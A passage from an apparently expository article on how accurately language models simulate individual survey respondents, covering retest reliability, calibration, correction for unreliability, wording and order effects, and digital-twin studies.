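It is therefore unclear how close the best simulation came to the limit. Its score of 72.8% is 92% of the retest agreement, but only 82% of the ceiling in the simplest calculation. There was some room for improvement, since Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, reached 75.2% after the researchers trained it on other participants' interviews, survey answers and replies to the same questions it had to predict answers to.

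On the yes/no questions alone, people's retest agreement was 88.4%, which coincidentally equals the ceiling calculated above for all the questions. The formula gives a ceiling of 93.8% for these questions, and the combined simulation scored 83.8% on them.

The retest also covers only people who came back. By the recruitment firm's count, 1,458 people completed the first wave and 1,052 returned. Those who didn't return had passed fewer comprehension checks in the economic games, and the simulations predicted their answers about 4 points less accurately. They might well have answered less consistently too.

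### Choosing the likeliest answer or imitating the person

A simulator is most accurate when it always gives each person's most likely answer, but this can distort the totals. If everyone in a group has a 70% chance of saying yes, about 70% will say yes in a survey, but the simulator will report 100%.

A conventional statistical model also showed this loss of variety. Park and colleagues trained a set of decision trees on the survey data, and the spread of its predictions was 0.85 times that of people's answers. The ratio was 0.87 for the combined simulation and 0.70 for the demographic one.

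Researchers can instead have the model assign a probability to every answer option. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants and found the probabilities well calibrated, meaning that answers assigned a 70% probability were correct about 70% of the time. A simulation can therefore give the same answer on nearly every run even when the model assigns considerable probability to other answers.

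The demographic simulation's probabilities were also calibrated, but they predicted people's answers barely better than assigning everyone the sample's overall percentages. On a scale where those percentages score 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1, the demographic simulation scored 0.03 and the combined simulation scored 0.28.

A calibrated 70% can mean that the woman wavers, saying yes on seven days out of ten, or that she has a fixed answer the model can't work out from her profile. Only repeated answers from the woman herself could distinguish these cases. A faithful simulation should give different answers on different days if she wavers, but the same answer every time if hers is fixed. In the fixed case, the 70% describes only the researcher's uncertainty about which answer she would give.

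### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Random error in people's answers also lowers correlations. If a simulator knew a person's steady opinion perfectly, its predictions would still have an imperfect correlation with the answers on one particular day. A formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced estimates what the correlation would be without such error. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

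corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(people's reliability × simulator's reliability)

For questions with ordered answers, the combined simulation's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers. People's retest correlation was 0.76, and the simulation's correlation between runs was about 0.98. Correcting for both kinds of inconsistency gives 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74. Nearly all of the correction is due to people's inconsistency, because the simulation hardly varied between runs. For yes/no questions, the correction raises the correlation from 0.76 to 0.82.

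A corrected correlation of 1 would mean that the simulator ranked people perfectly by their steady opinions. At 0.74, the simulator misses a good deal about people, even after we allow for their inconsistency. By the same formula, a perfect and completely steady simulator would reach a correlation of √0.76, or 0.87, with a single round of answers, so the retest correlation of 0.76, like retest agreement, isn't a ceiling.

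The correction narrows the gap between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5. In the interview simulations, it raised the correlation on ordered questions from 0.51 to 0.65 for GPT-4o and from 0.57 to 0.66 for Claude. GPT-4o's answers seem to have captured people's steady opinions about as well as Claude's, but with more random variation. If so, averaging several GPT-4o runs should close much of the uncorrected gap.

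Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of answers are unrelated. This assumption is doubtful when a prompt contains answers the person gave in the same sitting. If the woman is gloomy that day, she may express less confidence in Congress, the banks and the press, and a model given two of these answers can predict the third partly from her mood.

When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against the answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the combined prompt and 1.6 for the survey prompt, but by only 0.1 for the demographic prompt. The survey answers seem to have contained information about the day they were given as well as about the person. Real changes of opinion over the two weeks could also explain part of the drop.

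### What an unchanged retest leaves out

We can't infer from any of this how the woman would answer a different questionnaire. Suppose she says that a speech against religion should be allowed 90% of the time when the question mentions "the freedom" to speak, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If researchers ask her the same version twice, her two answers match 82% of the time for the version with "freedom" and 52% of the time for the other, an average of 67%.

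If they use one version first and the other later, she says yes to both with probability 0.9 × 0.6 and no to both with probability 0.1 × 0.4, so her two answers match with probability 58%. A retest using only the "freedom" version would have found her quite consistent, but it would not have measured the effect of the wording.

The two figures are only 9 points apart, although the wording changes her chance of saying yes by 30 points. In general, the extra disagreement between two versions is the square of the shift in probability, and 0.30² is 0.09. A shift of 10 points, which pollsters would consider large, adds just 1 point of disagreement. This may help explain why Jenke and King found that repeating the same priming question barely changed how often people switched. Even if the priming question had a modest effect on answers, it would hardly have changed the rate of switching.

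Park and colleagues asked the General Social Survey questions in the order the survey's documentation recommends, and randomised the order of the personality items and of the economic games. They report that people completed the same surveys in the second wave, so the General Social Survey order was presumably unchanged. It isn't clear whether each person got the same random orders again.

One of the survey's questions is whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and it comes after the question about a birth defect. Park and colleagues' figures imply that roughly nine in ten people answered it the same way both times they took the survey. The questions were in the same order both times, so this consistency is not evidence for or against the order effect that Schuman and Presser found for this pair.

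The retest did change one large part of the context. In the first wave, people took the survey after a two-hour interview about their lives, their politics, racism and their money problems. In the second wave, they took it without the interview. If the interview brought to mind things people would not otherwise have considered when answering, some of the 20.5% of answers that didn't match were context effects. Testing this would require a second group that took the survey twice without the interview.

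Unlike people, the model answered the questionnaire up to four questions at a time, after a persona prompt. The combined simulation was also given the person's other survey answers, but as background information rather than as part of an ongoing conversation. A retest can't show whether such a model would react to question order as people do.

### Four sources of variation

An example with two people and the two wordings of the speech question can help separate the effect of context from the other reasons answers vary. The woman says yes 90% of the time with "freedom" and 60% without it. A man dislikes the word and says yes 20% of the time with it and 30% without it. If researchers ask both people equally often with each wording, half of all the answers are yes.

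| Source | In the example | Share of the variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Over both wordings, she says yes 75% of the time and he does 25% | 25% | Ask the same people repeatedly, with several wordings |
| Context | Average support is 55% with "freedom" and 45% without it | 1% | Split ballot |
| Person by context | Leaving out "freedom" lowers her support by 30 points and raises his by 10 | 4% | Ask the same people repeatedly, with each wording |
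| Occasion | Each person's answers still vary when the wording stays the same | 70% | Unchanged retest |

The shares come from squared differences. A yes/no answer that is yes half the time has a variance of 0.25. Each person's average is 25 percentage points from the overall average, which contributes 0.25² = 0.0625, or 25% of the variance. Each wording's average is 5 points away, which contributes 0.0025, or 1%. Each combination of person and wording differs by 10 points from what those two effects predict, which contributes 0.01, or 4%. The remaining 0.175, or 70%, comes from the occasion.

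A 10-point wording effect therefore accounts for only 1% of the variation, but it can still be important because it could change which side wins a referendum. Even the 36-point difference over Communist reporters in 1948, the largest order effect described so far, would account for only about 13% if researchers had used the two orders equally often.

A researcher who used only the version with "freedom" would overestimate how much the two people differ. With that wording, one answers yes 90% of the time and the other 20%, so the stable difference between them would seem to account for 49% of the variation. Part of that difference exists only when the question is worded this way, but a researcher who repeated the question unchanged would attribute all of it to the people.

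Variation in a simulator's answers can be split the same way, with personas in place of people and repeated runs in place of occasions. In the Claude Opus 5.5 simulations, the model changed only 4% to 5% of its survey answers between runs, so almost all the variation had to come from differences between the persona prompts.

Kim and Cho's results allow a rough estimate of how much context changed the answers to one question. Between identical runs, 14% of personas changed their answer about short videos, and 32% did when the question order changed. If answers in random order were as repeatable as those in fixed order, the extra 18 points would mean that a typical persona's chance of reporting short videos shifted by about 42 points, since 0.42² is about 0.18. The overall share reporting short videos moved by only 27 points, which suggests that the order affected some personas much more than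 others or moved some in the opposite direction.

### Better matches and worse totals

Run-to-run agreement differs even between models released at about the same time. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey answered two questions about vaccines. The prompts gave each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and party. Each model answered ten times at a temperature of 0.2.

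Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between runs. It is 1 if all the runs agree and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on the question of whether vaccines are safe and 0.77 on the question about confidence in the government's oversight of Covid-19 vaccine safety.

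The steadier models weren't reliably more accurate. In the real survey, 4% of people disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 34% with almost perfect consistency, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. An ordinary statistical model using the same six facts matched individuals' answers clearly better than the language models did in four of the six comparisons and about equally well in the other two.

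Huang and Lee then rewrote the prompt. The basic version casually addressed the model as if it were the respondent and described the person in sentences, with party last. Other versions put party earlier or presented the person as a formal survey record with labelled fields. The researchers used weighted kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and penalises large misses more than small ones, to measure how well the predictions matched individuals. For the totals, they calculated how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to reproduce the real distribution.

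The formal prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's weighted kappa on confidence in oversight by 0.078, but moved its predicted distribution 0.038 of a step further from the real one on the three-point scale. It brought the other two models' distributions closer to the real one.

Better individual predictions can give worse totals. Suppose that five of ten people say yes. One set of predictions is wrong about two of the people who say yes and two of those who say no. It is right about six people, and because its errors cancel, it also predicts the correct total of five yes answers. Another set is wrong only about two of the people who say no. It is right about eight people but predicts seven yes answers.

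Weighted kappa can also rise without any improvement in individual predictions, because it depends partly on how widely the predictions are spread. Huang and Lee found that the formal prompt raised Claude's kappa by 0.046, averaged over the three positions for party, but also slightly raised its average squared error. The evidence of a real improvement was better with party last, where the average absolute error fell, although the fall narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

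The error in the totals rose only slightly, from 0.37 to about 0.41 of a step, and the increase came from one model's answers to one question. On vaccine safety, the formal prompt brought Claude's distribution closer to the real one. Still, a researcher who chooses a prompt by how well it predicts individuals could make a simulated poll less accurate.

### The same prompt and a changed prompt

Run-to-run agreement measures how consistently a simulator answers an identical prompt, which is separate from whether its answers stay the same when the prompt changes. They should stay the same only if the change wouldn't affect people's answers, as when a researcher merely reformats the persona prompt.

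Huang and Lee made a change of this kind by stating the person's income as a bracket instead of an exact amount, or by adding the year on which the dollar values were based. Between 80% and 95% of predictions stayed the same. With the casual prompt, however, using the bracket moved GPT-5.4-mini's predicted answers about vaccine safety 0.12 of a step further from the real distribution and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.13 of a step closer. Claude's totals shifted with this minor edit even though its predictions were almost perfectly consistent when the prompt didn't change. Earlier tests of paraphrased prompts had found the same kind of sensitivity.

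The same prompt can also give different results later. When Huang and Lee reran their prompts after one or two months, the formal prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's kappa on the oversight question by 0.125, compared with 0.057 the first time. They can't tell whether the company had changed the model or the two batches of runs differed by chance. Running a prompt ten times in one afternoon wouldn't reveal this kind of variation.

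In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulated effects were usually in the right direction but much too large. In one experiment, people read that a nursing home employee had switched patients' medication, either on purpose or by accident. Those told it was on purpose more often chose a follow-up task about blame and punishment. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations among people and 0.81 in the combined simulation. Across the five experiments, the combined simulation exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9 and the demographic one by 8.2, much as the simulated voters overreacted to news frames.

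Simulated people who saw the same version gave less varied answers than real people did. This inflated the effect sizes, which divide the difference between two groups by the spread of answers within each group. In the four experiments with a clear human effect, the smaller spread accounted for about 37% of the combined simulation's exaggeration, and larger differences between the groups accounted for the rest.

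A simulator can also be too steady when the prompt changes. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested this with Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. They used each person's answers to build a digital twin with each of six models. Across 17 tasks, the twins were 67.8% to 72.0% accurate, close to the 71.72% that the dataset's creators had reported for theirs. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same item was mostly below 0.30, and in about half the tasks it was no better than chance. The twins predicted people's general response better than they predicted which people would answer differently.

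Some tasks showed different people different versions of a question. In one, an arbitrary number preceded the question of how many countries Africa has. People's estimates tend to move towards such a number, but the twins' estimates hardly moved. With three of the models, the twins gave the correct answer, 54, at least 93% of the time. The twins from the three DeepSeek models also did not reproduce the gain-loss framing effect. They were equally cautious whether the outcomes were gains or losses.

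Twin-2K-500 also includes a task on probability matching, which Jenke and King discuss. This is the habit of spreading one's choices instead of always picking the likelier option. Only 30% of people always picked the likelier option, while the twins did so every time with all six models.
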